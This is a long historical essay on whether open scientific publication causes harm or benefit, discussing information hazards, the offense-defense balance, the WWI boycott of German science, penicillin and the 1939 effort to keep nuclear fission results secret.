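# The historical record of open scientific publication and its outcomes

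## How to tell whether publishing caused an outcome

Open publication is the practice of making a scientific result available to anyone, in a journal, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), a patent, a database or a code repository. Scientists have worked this way since the first journals appeared in 1665, mostly assuming that it does more good than harm. The alternative is withholding, in which authors, editors or a state decide not to publish all or part of a result. Physicists argued over withholding in 1939, when nuclear fission was new, and cryptographers, virologists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have had the same argument since.

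People on both sides of the debate over open publication cite cases in which a result was published and something good or terrible followed. Such a case is evidence for or against publishing only if the publication made a difference, and the order of events isn't enough to show that it did. The people who used the knowledge may have got it from a spy or worked it out themselves. Judging a case therefore requires asking what would have happened without the publication, including whether the same people would have got the knowledge another way.

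Nobody can observe what would have happened without publication. A natural experiment is a fair substitute, in which an event outside researchers' control closes or opens access for some scientists and not others, so that a historian can compare the two groups. Such events are rare, and in most cases the historian has to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

### Harm that came by another route

Much of the harm that people blame on open science came through other channels. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the British atomic project from 1941 and the American one from 1943, and passed classified information to the Soviet Union. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020). MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* reports that he later said he thought the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb. Fuchs committed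 espionage, even though his reason resembles an argument for openness. He gave secret material only to the Soviet Union, so nobody else could check it, build on it or prepare for its consequences.

Leaks are a separate case. In May 2017 the WannaCry software, also called "WannaCrypt", spread around the world and locked people out of their data until they paid a ransom. It relied on attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months before the attack. The dangerous knowledge began as a government secret, so if the episode is evidence about openness at all, it counts against keeping flaws secret in order to exploit them.

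A technology can also spread through several channels at once. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) follows the career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme using stolen designs. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the centrifuge industry, and in late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs. A year later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. His network later sold equipment to other countries. It reportedly shipped centrifuge parts to Iran from the late 1980s, and it supplied Libya from 1997, starting with 20 assembled machines and components for 200 more. Khan's laboratory also published technical papers on centrifuge design from 1987, with details that the United States and Europe would normally classify. A Pakistani-style centrifuge found in Iran could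 therefore be the result of espionage, equipment sales or publication, and equipment sales are a more likely explanation than publication.

Research can cause harm before its results are published. Janet Parker, a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died on 11 September 1978, the last person known to have died of smallpox, as *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* records. The virus had escaped from a laboratory at the school, so a ban on publishing the research would not have prevented her death. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the outbreak, thought the rationale for the work doubtful and the laboratory accommodation inadequate. These criticisms concern whether and where the research should have been done.

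### Why publish, and why make exceptions

The usual argument for openness is that it helps scientists correct errors. In 2010 the journal *Science* published a claim that a microbe from Mono Lake in California could build arsenic into its own molecules. Because the paper was public, other laboratories could test it, and two studies in the same journal contradicted it in 2012, as Scientific American's *'Arsenic Life' Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports. Critics also pointed out that the original team had not purified its samples well enough. Specialists therefore had the correction within two years, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, and its authors still disagree with the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025).

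Publication also lets scientists build on results they did not produce, and it reaches users the author would never have thought to contact. It lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, which they need to know to hold anyone to account. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as saying that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is".

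The evidence on the size of these benefits is weaker than one might expect for such an old practice. *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) covers 485 studies of how openness affects research. The most common topic was whether free articles are cited more than paywalled ones. An earlier review of 134 studies on that question judged only three to have a low risk of bias. One of the three found a citation advantage, one found it in parts of the data, and one found none.

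Free papers might have done well even if they hadn't been free, because authors may choose to make their best papers free and funders who require free access may also pick better projects. One study estimated that papers with openly shared gene data received 69% more citations. A later study by the same lead author, which controlled for other differences between the papers, estimated 9%.

There is even less evidence on wider benefits. Cole, Kormann and colleagues (2024), in *The societal impact of Open Science*, found 196 studies, most of them about volunteers taking part in research. Tsipouri, Liarti and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Open Science*, found signs of faster and cheaper research but call the evidence limited. Much of this literature compares free articles with paywalled ones, which a determined reader can still get, so it provides little evidence about results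 that were never published.

The case for exceptions rests on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information. He points out that even people who generally favour knowledge accept some ignorance, for instance to keep juries impartial or patients anonymous. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, can be hazardous. A bare idea can be hazardous too, since a capable developer who learns that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out how to build one. Even drawing attention to something already in print can help an adversary who does not know which of a thousand possible weapons to try. For example, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019), when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in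 the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they must think such weapons useful and began its own programme. Bostrom lists only harms and says he does not weigh them against the benefits.

In biology, the problem arises with dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. Nearly all biology fits that description, so attention has focused on a few kinds of work. The best known is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments are those that make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit to society.

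Journals that screened submissions for security risks flagged very few. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals gave extra security review to 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000. The publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them on security grounds. These figures don't prove that dangerous papers are rare, because Rappert suspects that the review process was flawed. Nobody had specified how to weigh a future harm against a future benefit, and reviewers got little information on how past decisions had turned out.

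### Who gains from a published result

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more usable way of weighing the two. They ask whether a published result helps those who would do harm more than those who would prevent it. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, had already noticed that the computer experts' saying that there is "no security through obscurity" contradicts the soldiers' saying that "loose lips sink ships". Each can be right in its own field, and Shevlane and Dafoe explain what the difference depends on.

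Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. To use a paper, they have to come across it and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from a paper. Attackers can also learn from defensive work, since knowing how a detector is designed can help them evade it.

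The same two questions apply to defenders, who gain nothing from a publication if they already know about the threat. They also need a defence that exists, people willing to look for it, and a way to spread it once found.

Software does well on this test because a programmer can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of machines over the internet. This is why people who find security flaws customarily practice coordinated disclosure, telling the product's maker first and the public after a set delay. Locks do worse. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. For some viruses there may be no remedy to distribute, as the long and so far unsuccessful search for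 an HIV vaccine suggests. The design of a uranium centrifuge does worst, because it helps a country build a bomb and is no use for building shelters.

A publication therefore most helps people who can apply a result but could not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. It excludes world-class weapons laboratories, which do not need the paper, and lone amateurs, who cannot use it. The zone's width depends on what the publication contains. An insight that only a handful of living people could have had is new to nearly everyone, however capable, while ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with almost no skill. Lewis and colleagues conclude that an easily rediscovered fact is fairly safe to share if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, but that if they are many and unskilled, most of them may never have managed even an easy step alone.

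Since different parts of a result help different people, there are choices between full publication and silence. One is tiered access, which means publishing a summary to all and giving sensitive details only to vetted users. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a version with four levels, one of which lets approved outsiders repeat a study with material that the public never sees. At the other extreme are open weights, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge such models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add to what closed models and older technology already allow, which is the counterfactual question under another name. (Shevlane and Dafoe's own view is that openness protects less in AI than in software security.)

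Researchers now use this reasoning to justify publishing particular papers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how planted posts can sway the answers of AI search tools, defends its release by arguing that firms already sell the technique and that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do. It withholds the templates for producing such posts. The argument is reasonable, though the researchers making it had an interest in publishing.

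When a rival paper is already on its way, it reduces the influence of the first one, perhaps to a head start of a few months. A single paper may therefore have changed almost nothing, even where the general habit of publishing changed a great deal. Scientists often argue that withholding is pointless because another group will publish the same thing next year. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right as advice to an author, since otherwise every scientist could use the others as an excuse, but a historian judging what one paper caused has to take the rival paper into account.

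### An example with invented numbers

Ethicists have long suggested multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. *Dual-use decision making* quotes Miller and Selgelid, who concede that this quantifies the danger only "crudely". Working through the calculation still helps show how each part affects the result. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a paper describes a method of attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that one person might want to use it. There is a 30% chance that he lacked the knowledge and would not have got it elsewhere. If he does learn it from the paper, there is a 5% chance that he could and would use it. The expected toll of publishing is

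1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 15 deaths.

Suppose the paper also prompts a defence that averts 40 deaths. Publishing then saves a net 25 lives. The defence can avert more deaths than the paper causes because it also works against a man who knew the method already. There was a 70% chance that he already knew it, which at the same 5% meant 35 expected deaths whether or not anyone published.

If few people adopt the defence, so that it averts only 5 deaths, the same paper causes a net 10 expected deaths. Publishing also does net harm if the defence works as well as before but there is a 90% chance that the attacker needed the paper. The expected toll then rises to 45 deaths, 5 more than the defence averts.

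Hardly any real case comes with figures like these. The disaster killed 1,000 people in every version of the example, yet the verdict changed twice, so the size of a disaster settles little. The arithmetic also omits everything that Shevlane and Dafoe omit, such as cures and economic growth, which could outweigh a loss of 10 lives many times over. With the original numbers, publication leads to an attack in only 15 cases out of 1,000, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence that a paper was safe. This problem gets worse when one tries to forecast from the record. Any such forecast also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the new one, and two cases that look alike may differ in the factors that determined the result.

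For each episode in the history of open science, then, there are four things to find out.

1. What was published? An idea, a full method and a working tool help different people, and sometimes the answer is that nobody published anything.
2. Who used it? A weapons programme that collected a paper has not necessarily used it, and the defenders count as users too.
3. Would they have had it anyway? This is usually the hardest to answer, and the answer may be "yes, but two years later".
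4. What followed? That includes the cures and repairs as well as the deaths, and any harm that people expected and that never came.

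## How open publication became the rule, and what was lost when it broke down, 1665 to 1938

Before there were journals, scientists had good reasons to keep their discoveries secret. Around 1515 Scipione del Ferro, a mathematician in Bologna, solved a class of cubic equations and told almost nobody how. Mathematicians defended their posts in public contests, and a method that no rival knew could win one. Niccolò Tartaglia rediscovered the method in 1535 and used it to win a contest. He told Gerolamo Cardano in 1539, but only after Cardano swore to keep it secret. Cardano published it in 1545 after learning that del Ferro had found it first. Secrecy could also lead to deaths. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, kept the design of their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century, while women in obstructed labour who were not their patients went without.

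Some scientists used anagrams to claim credit for a discovery without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo wrote in Latin that he had seen Saturn as three bodies, scrambled the sentence's 37 letters, and sent them to the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler unscrambled them wrongly and thought the message was about the moons of Mars. If someone else had announced the same observation, Galileo could have revealed the solution to show that he was first, but until he did, nobody else could check or use his finding.

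A dated, sealed note left with an academy served the same purpose. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent one to the Paris Academy of Sciences in February 1940 and died that June. The note stayed sealed until 2000, and by then other mathematicians had long since developed much of the same theory independently.

David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, traces the secrecy to deeper causes than personal rivalry. Medieval writers wanted to keep knowledge that gave power over material things away from the "vulgar multitude", an early version of the argument from information hazards. Guilds bound craftsmen to silence about their methods, and merchants hid their trade routes. Alchemists kept working in secret into the 18th century, long after other scientists had begun to publish.

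### Credit in exchange for disclosure

Denis de Sallo began the *Journal des Sçavans* in Paris in January 1665, with state backing, mainly to review new books. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, followed with *Philosophical Transactions* in March. The Royal Society's *History of Philosophical Transactions* gives Oldenburg's aims as promoting the new science and perhaps making some money.

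Money helped shape the journal. *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers* (Moxham, 2016) shows that Oldenburg first planned a handwritten newsletter for wealthy subscribers at eight to ten pounds a year. Too few people wanted it, but more than 300 bought a printed journal for ten or eleven shillings a year. He filled it with news, rumours, requests for experiments and items copied from the Paris journal without acknowledgement. Few people at first saw it as the place to publish finished research. It reached readers whom the Society's meetings could not, and even a fellow who attended every meeting would have found much that was new to him. By Moxham's count, 62 of the 118 articles in the first volume had never come up in the Society's minutes.

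Oldenburg could offer contributors a public record of who had found something first. In a November 1664 letter quoted in *The Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, he told the chemist Robert Boyle that if they registered the person and date of each discovery, "the honor of the invention will be reliably preserved to all posterity". He took this seriously enough to disown an issue that seemed to endorse a French claim to the first human blood transfusion. Somebody had brought it out without him in 1667, while he was a prisoner in the Tower of London on suspicion of passing information to the Dutch.

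An author who published in such a journal gave up the secret and got recognised priority in return. An anagram also protected priority, but a journal let everyone else use the result at once. This arrangement took a long time to settle. Fyfe's *Behind the scenes of Philosophical Transactions* describes the early items as short and mostly anonymous. The Society only later began using the date it received a paper to decide priority. From the 1830s it also asked fellows for written reports on whether to publish.

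Referees could keep a result from other scientists as effectively as a secretive author could. In 1845 John James Waterston sent the Society a paper explaining the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, and the Society archived the manuscript instead of printing it in full. Lord Rayleigh found it there and published it in 1892. Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell had published similar theories by 1860, so the theory was delayed by perhaps 15 years and Waterston missed out on most of the credit.

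### Patrons and norms

A scientist might agree to publish to establish priority, but somebody also had to pay for the work. David argues that princes paid for it because they wanted prestige. Rulers kept scholars partly for practical jobs, such as improving weapons and draining land, and partly for display. A practical invention was sometimes worth more kept secret, but a scholar added to his patron's prestige only if other courts had heard of him. When Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610, he named them after the Medici family and urged Grand Duke Cosimo II to send telescopes to other rulers so they could see the moons themselves.

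The growing use of mathematics gave patrons another reason to favour openness. A duke could judge a painter's work himself, but he couldn't tell a good mathematician from a fraud, and sponsoring a fraud was embarrassing. Patrons therefore relied on other mathematicians, who could judge only work they had seen. From the mid-16th century, well before any journal existed, mathematicians judged one another's work through public challenges, prize problems and networks of letters.

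Europe's many courts also helped. A discovery that brought glory to one ruler did little for his rivals, so rulers competed for the same scholars, who got better terms and more freedom than a single employer would have given them. David contrasts this with imperial China, which had the talent but a single political authority, and where open science did not take hold.

A comparison with only one other civilisation is weak evidence, and the theory is easier to illustrate than to test, but it does fit the dates. Europeans founded some 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the 16th century, and most of the early ones had little to do with science. Scientists adopted an existing habit of meeting and sharing. If David is right, nobody chose open science after weighing its benefits against its dangers. It grew up in fields like astronomy and algebra, where a published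 result could hardly hurt anyone, under patrons who still had reason to keep militarily useful inventions secret. In a later version of the argument, *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, David (2004) calls open science "a fragile cultural legacy" of European history.

By the 20th century scientists had come to see openness as a duty. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described it as one of four norms that scientists hold each other to. He called it "communism", meaning common ownership. Under this norm, discoveries belong to the whole community and should not be kept secret. Discoverers own only the recognition, which would explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over priority. The norm would also explain the mixed reputation of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century chemist who left important results unpublished. The novelist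 Aldous Huxley thought his behaviour selfish and antisocial.

Merton inferred the norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, so his essay is good evidence of what they believed they owed one another but weaker evidence of how they behaved. He saw that war strained the norms, citing the scientists who in 1914 accused colleagues in enemy countries of dishonesty and incompetence.

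### Ammonia and gas

Chemists' work also first contributed to killing on an industrial scale in the First World War, and it is hard to say how much of that to blame on publication. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, using high pressure and a catalyst. The chemical firm BASF turned this into an industrial process and opened a plant in 1913, intending to sell fertiliser. By common estimates, fertiliser made this way now helps to feed nearly half of humanity. Factories can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, the starting point for most explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, the German state paid BASF to make nitrates for munitions.

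Germany would have had the Haber process for making ammonia even if Haber had published nothing, because BASF, a German firm, owned it. Other countries had his papers and patents but still struggled to make the process work. During the First World War, the United States built an ammonia plant in Alabama that never worked properly, because the patents did not convey BASF's tacit knowledge of catalysts and high-pressure engineering. But Haber had drawn on decades of openly published chemistry. Without that literature, there might have been no process, and therefore no explosives or fertiliser made with it.

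Haber also directed the German gas programme, which released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical. John Davy had described phosgene, which caused most of the war's gas deaths, in *Philosophical Transactions* in 1812, and dye makers used it routinely. Preventing its use as a weapon by controlling publication would have meant starting a century earlier and giving up a good deal of useful chemistry.

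The armies added money, factories, trained troops and some of the best chemists alive. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) lists James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, all later Nobel laureates, among Haber's team. Victor Grignard, who already had a Nobel Prize, led the French unit. The British released their own chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres. Because the chemistry was common knowledge, British scientists also identified the German gas within days, and soldiers had crude masks within weeks. States and firms did the harmful work, and no single paper can be called the cause of these deaths.

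### The boycott of German science

The First World War directly damaged scientific openness, and the damage provides the best early evidence of what openness is worth. Before 1914, scientists in Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war split the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting their army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists retaliated by founding the International Research Council, which shut Central scientists out of associations and meetings. German scientists could attend no international conferences in 1919 and were still unwelcome at about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

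Iaria and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment. They measured the fall in access using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A German chemistry journal that had taken 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914.

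The share of references to recent work from the enemy camp also fell by 0.22 relative to the share for work from home, a drop of about 85%. It is more likely that scientists didn't know about the new enemy papers than that they read them and refused to cite them out of spite, because they went on citing enemy papers from before the war as much as ever. The titles of papers in the two camps also grew less alike.

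The main comparison is between scientists who had depended on enemy research and scientists who had not. Among American biochemists' pre-war citations to leading research, 32% were to work from what became the enemy camp, mostly German. For American biologists the figure was 6%. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if the biochemists' output fell further after 1914, lost access to German work is a plausible reason. Iaria and colleagues made this comparison for 8,734 university scientists across many countries and fields, from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, they estimated

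change in a scientist's output after 1914 = β₁ × (reliance on enemy-camp frontier research) + β₂ × (reliance on frontier research from friendly foreign countries),

where "frontier" means the papers that became the most cited 1% in their field, reliance is the share of pre-war citations that went to them, and scientists who relied on frontier research from home are the baseline. The full equation also allows for differences between individual scientists, between years and between career stages. β₁ came out at −1.727 for papers published, measured in standard deviations. The table gives the effects for a field like American biochemistry compared with one like American biology.

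| Outcome, per scientist per year | Relative change after 1914 |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer, a fall of 33% |
| Chance of a paper that led to a Nobel nomination | down by 0.001, about the whole pre-war rate |
| New scientific terms in paper titles | 0.07 standard deviations fewer |
| Uses of those terms in later US patents | 0.05 standard deviations fewer |

The changes in the last two rows are larger than they look, because the average scientist introduced only about 0.04 new terms a year, and 0.07 standard deviations is roughly 0.02 terms. For the patent measure, Iaria and colleagues searched 2.5 million US patents for words that scientists had coined 15 to 30 years earlier, such as "magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens. The Nobel result is the most striking but rests on small numbers, since only 234 scientists in the sample had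 a nominated paper.

Losing access to the best work did the most damage. When the researchers widened their definition of frontier research from the top 1% of papers to the top 3%, the estimated effect fell by more than half, and at 5% it fell again. Scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others, but the less productive half lost a larger share of their output.

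The war could have reduced output in other ways, but the result held when the researchers allowed for war deaths, left out chemists (who might have been busy with weapons), and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. One part of the argument is weaker, because scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output. Their loss was about half that of scientists cut off from the enemy camp, and in the main analysis the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

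Journals, conferences, visits and letters broke down at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss each caused. German journals were reaching Harvard again in the early 1920s, though slowly, but most scientists who had depended on German work showed no relative recovery by 1930. This may mean that personal contact mattered as well as print, but research programmes that had declined during the war could also explain it. Iaria and colleagues include meetings and guidance from leading scientists in their definition of "access".

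The estimates are also relative, showing that some scientists fell behind others but not how much world science lost in total. They count papers and patents, so they would miss any harm that the breakdown prevented. Most importantly, these scientists lost touch with the research of whole countries for years, which is very different from losing access to one dangerous paper. The study is strong evidence that a general retreat from openness would do considerable harm to science. Later natural experiments on wartime patent secrecy and on genome data give more direct evidence about the effects of withholding particular results.

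### An unexpected reader

The value of a single paper can also be unpredictable, which averages like these don't show. In 1929 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, reported that a mould produced a substance that killed certain bacteria. He called it penicillin, and in the title of his paper he recommended it for isolating the bacterium then called *B. influenzae* in the laboratory. He suggested it might also work as an antiseptic, but he could not purify it. A group of London chemists tried in the early 1930s and gave up.

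In 1938 Ernst Chain, a biochemist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, came across Fleming's paper on penicillin at Oxford. He and Howard Florey were planning a study of the substances that microbes make against one another. Their building already had a culture of Fleming's mould, because he had shared it years before. In May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the untreated mice had died and the four treated mice were alive.

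Fleming could not have known in 1929 who would need his paper, and an editor asked to estimate its value would probably have said it described a handy laboratory technique. Publication alone didn't produce the drug. The paper sat in libraries for nine years until someone with the right chemical skills took an interest.

Chain and Florey might have found an antibiotic without Fleming's paper on penicillin, because they meant to study several antibacterial substances and scientists had seen moulds suppress bacteria since the 19th century. We can only guess whether they would have found penicillin, and how soon. Even a delay of four or five years would have made penicillin too late for the soldiers whom army doctors treated with it in the last years of the Second World War.

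## Nuclear fission: the attempt to stop publication, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin without at first realising it. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, physicists who had fled the Nazis, explained that the nucleus had broken in two, a process that became known as nuclear fission.

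Journals printed both findings within weeks. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), the Columbia University physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook on 27 January 1939 that his group had agreed to keep its fission work "rigorously quiet". But Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had told a conference in Washington about fission on 26 January, and by 28 January it was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. It was too late to keep fission secret, so the argument over secrecy was about later discoveries.

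The first thing they wanted to know was how many neutrons each fission released. It takes a neutron to split a uranium nucleus, and if the splitting releases new neutrons, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape from the uranium, though, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The reaction keeps going only if

(neutrons released per fission) × (share of them that cause another fission) ≥ 1.

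In the spring of 1939, physicists at Columbia estimated that each fission released about 2 neutrons, and a team in Paris estimated 3.5. The true figure is about 2.5. A chain reaction looked barely possible with 2 neutrons per fission, because half of them would have to cause another fission to sustain it. With 3.5, only 29% would have to, and a reactor or even a bomb began to look practical.

### Szilard's proposal

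Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, thought of a neutron chain reaction more than five years before he knew of any element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and for the elements he then had in mind they were right. They also suspected that he had patented the idea to make money, and they found secrecy foreign to science.

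By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia from Italy, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not a remote possibility if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

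On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as was every other nuclear laboratory, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

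Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group soon did the same by another method. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller then met in Washington. Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's decision to have the journal hold the papers.

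That agreement ended when they learned that Joliot's team had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was now no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He argued that if Columbia kept silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

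Szilard's friends used the time to recruit others. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a detailed plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also agreed, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had been doing similar experiments.

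### Why the French refused

Joliot's team replied in early April that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had issued a press release on 24 February about neutrons that Richard Roberts had observed at the Carnegie Institution. These were delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit in small numbers some seconds after fission and which cannot sustain a chain reaction. But a second release, on 16 March, wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. To readers in Paris, it looked as if the Americans were announcing the important results themselves. Szilard cabled to explain the difference between the two discoveries and repeated his request. Joliot answered that he thought they should publish.

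Joliot had other reasons to publish besides the mistaken press release. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also expected nuclear power to come long before nuclear weapons, because the only bomb anyone then had in mind needed tons of natural uranium. They would need money to develop nuclear power, and might not get it if another team published first.

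The French also doubted that the other laboratories would comply. Nobody had attempted such a pact before, and as far as the French knew, the people behind this one were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Even if everyone joined, the French reasoned, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany, where physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history released in August 1945, gives a simpler explanation: Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined.

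Some of these reasons were self-interested, but most were sensible given what the French knew. They did not know how much support Szilard had already found.

Pegram was unaware of it too, and decided that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and mistakenly concluded that the news was out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep it secret.

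### What the April paper set off

The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939. Badash and colleagues trace what happened in Germany over the next week. Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the education ministry after his colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner". On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. The education ministry's experts met on 29 April and decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and a ban on exporting uranium compounds followed. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted to fission.

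George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, read the same paper and warned the British government. On 26 April the minister for defence coordination asked colleagues to try to buy up the Belgian supply of uranium. In the Soviet Union the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city.

The timing leaves little doubt that the paper set off the British and German approaches, but Germany might have acted even without it. Hahn's institute was in Berlin, and in June his colleague Siegfried Flügge published a review in an open German journal, calculating that a large enough mass of uranium would explode. The Germans could have counted the neutrons themselves, although the experiment was difficult and Weart knew of only two groups doing it that spring, in Paris and New York. A successful pact might therefore have delayed the German project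 by some months, but this is a guess, and war would have given German scientists another reason to approach the army by September.

The paper's effect on Britain did not last either. By the autumn the government's scientific advisers doubted that a bomb was possible, and work nearly stopped. Work revived in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare isotope of uranium. Peierls had hesitated to draw attention to critical mass, but he published on it in 1939 because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium very unlikely.

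### The unilateralist's curse

Most of the people whom Szilard's group approached agreed to keep quiet, and the plan failed anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this should be expected. Suppose that N groups have a result, and that each independently publishes it with probability p. Secrecy requires every one of them to hold back, so it survives with probability

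(1 − p)^N.

If five groups each independently have a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one publishes about two times out of three. For a 90% chance of secrecy, each group's chance of publishing would have to be about 2%.

This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish. In the 2013 working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, each group wants only the common good and estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If publishing is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each group has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. With five groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and the most optimistic group in effect decides for all of them.

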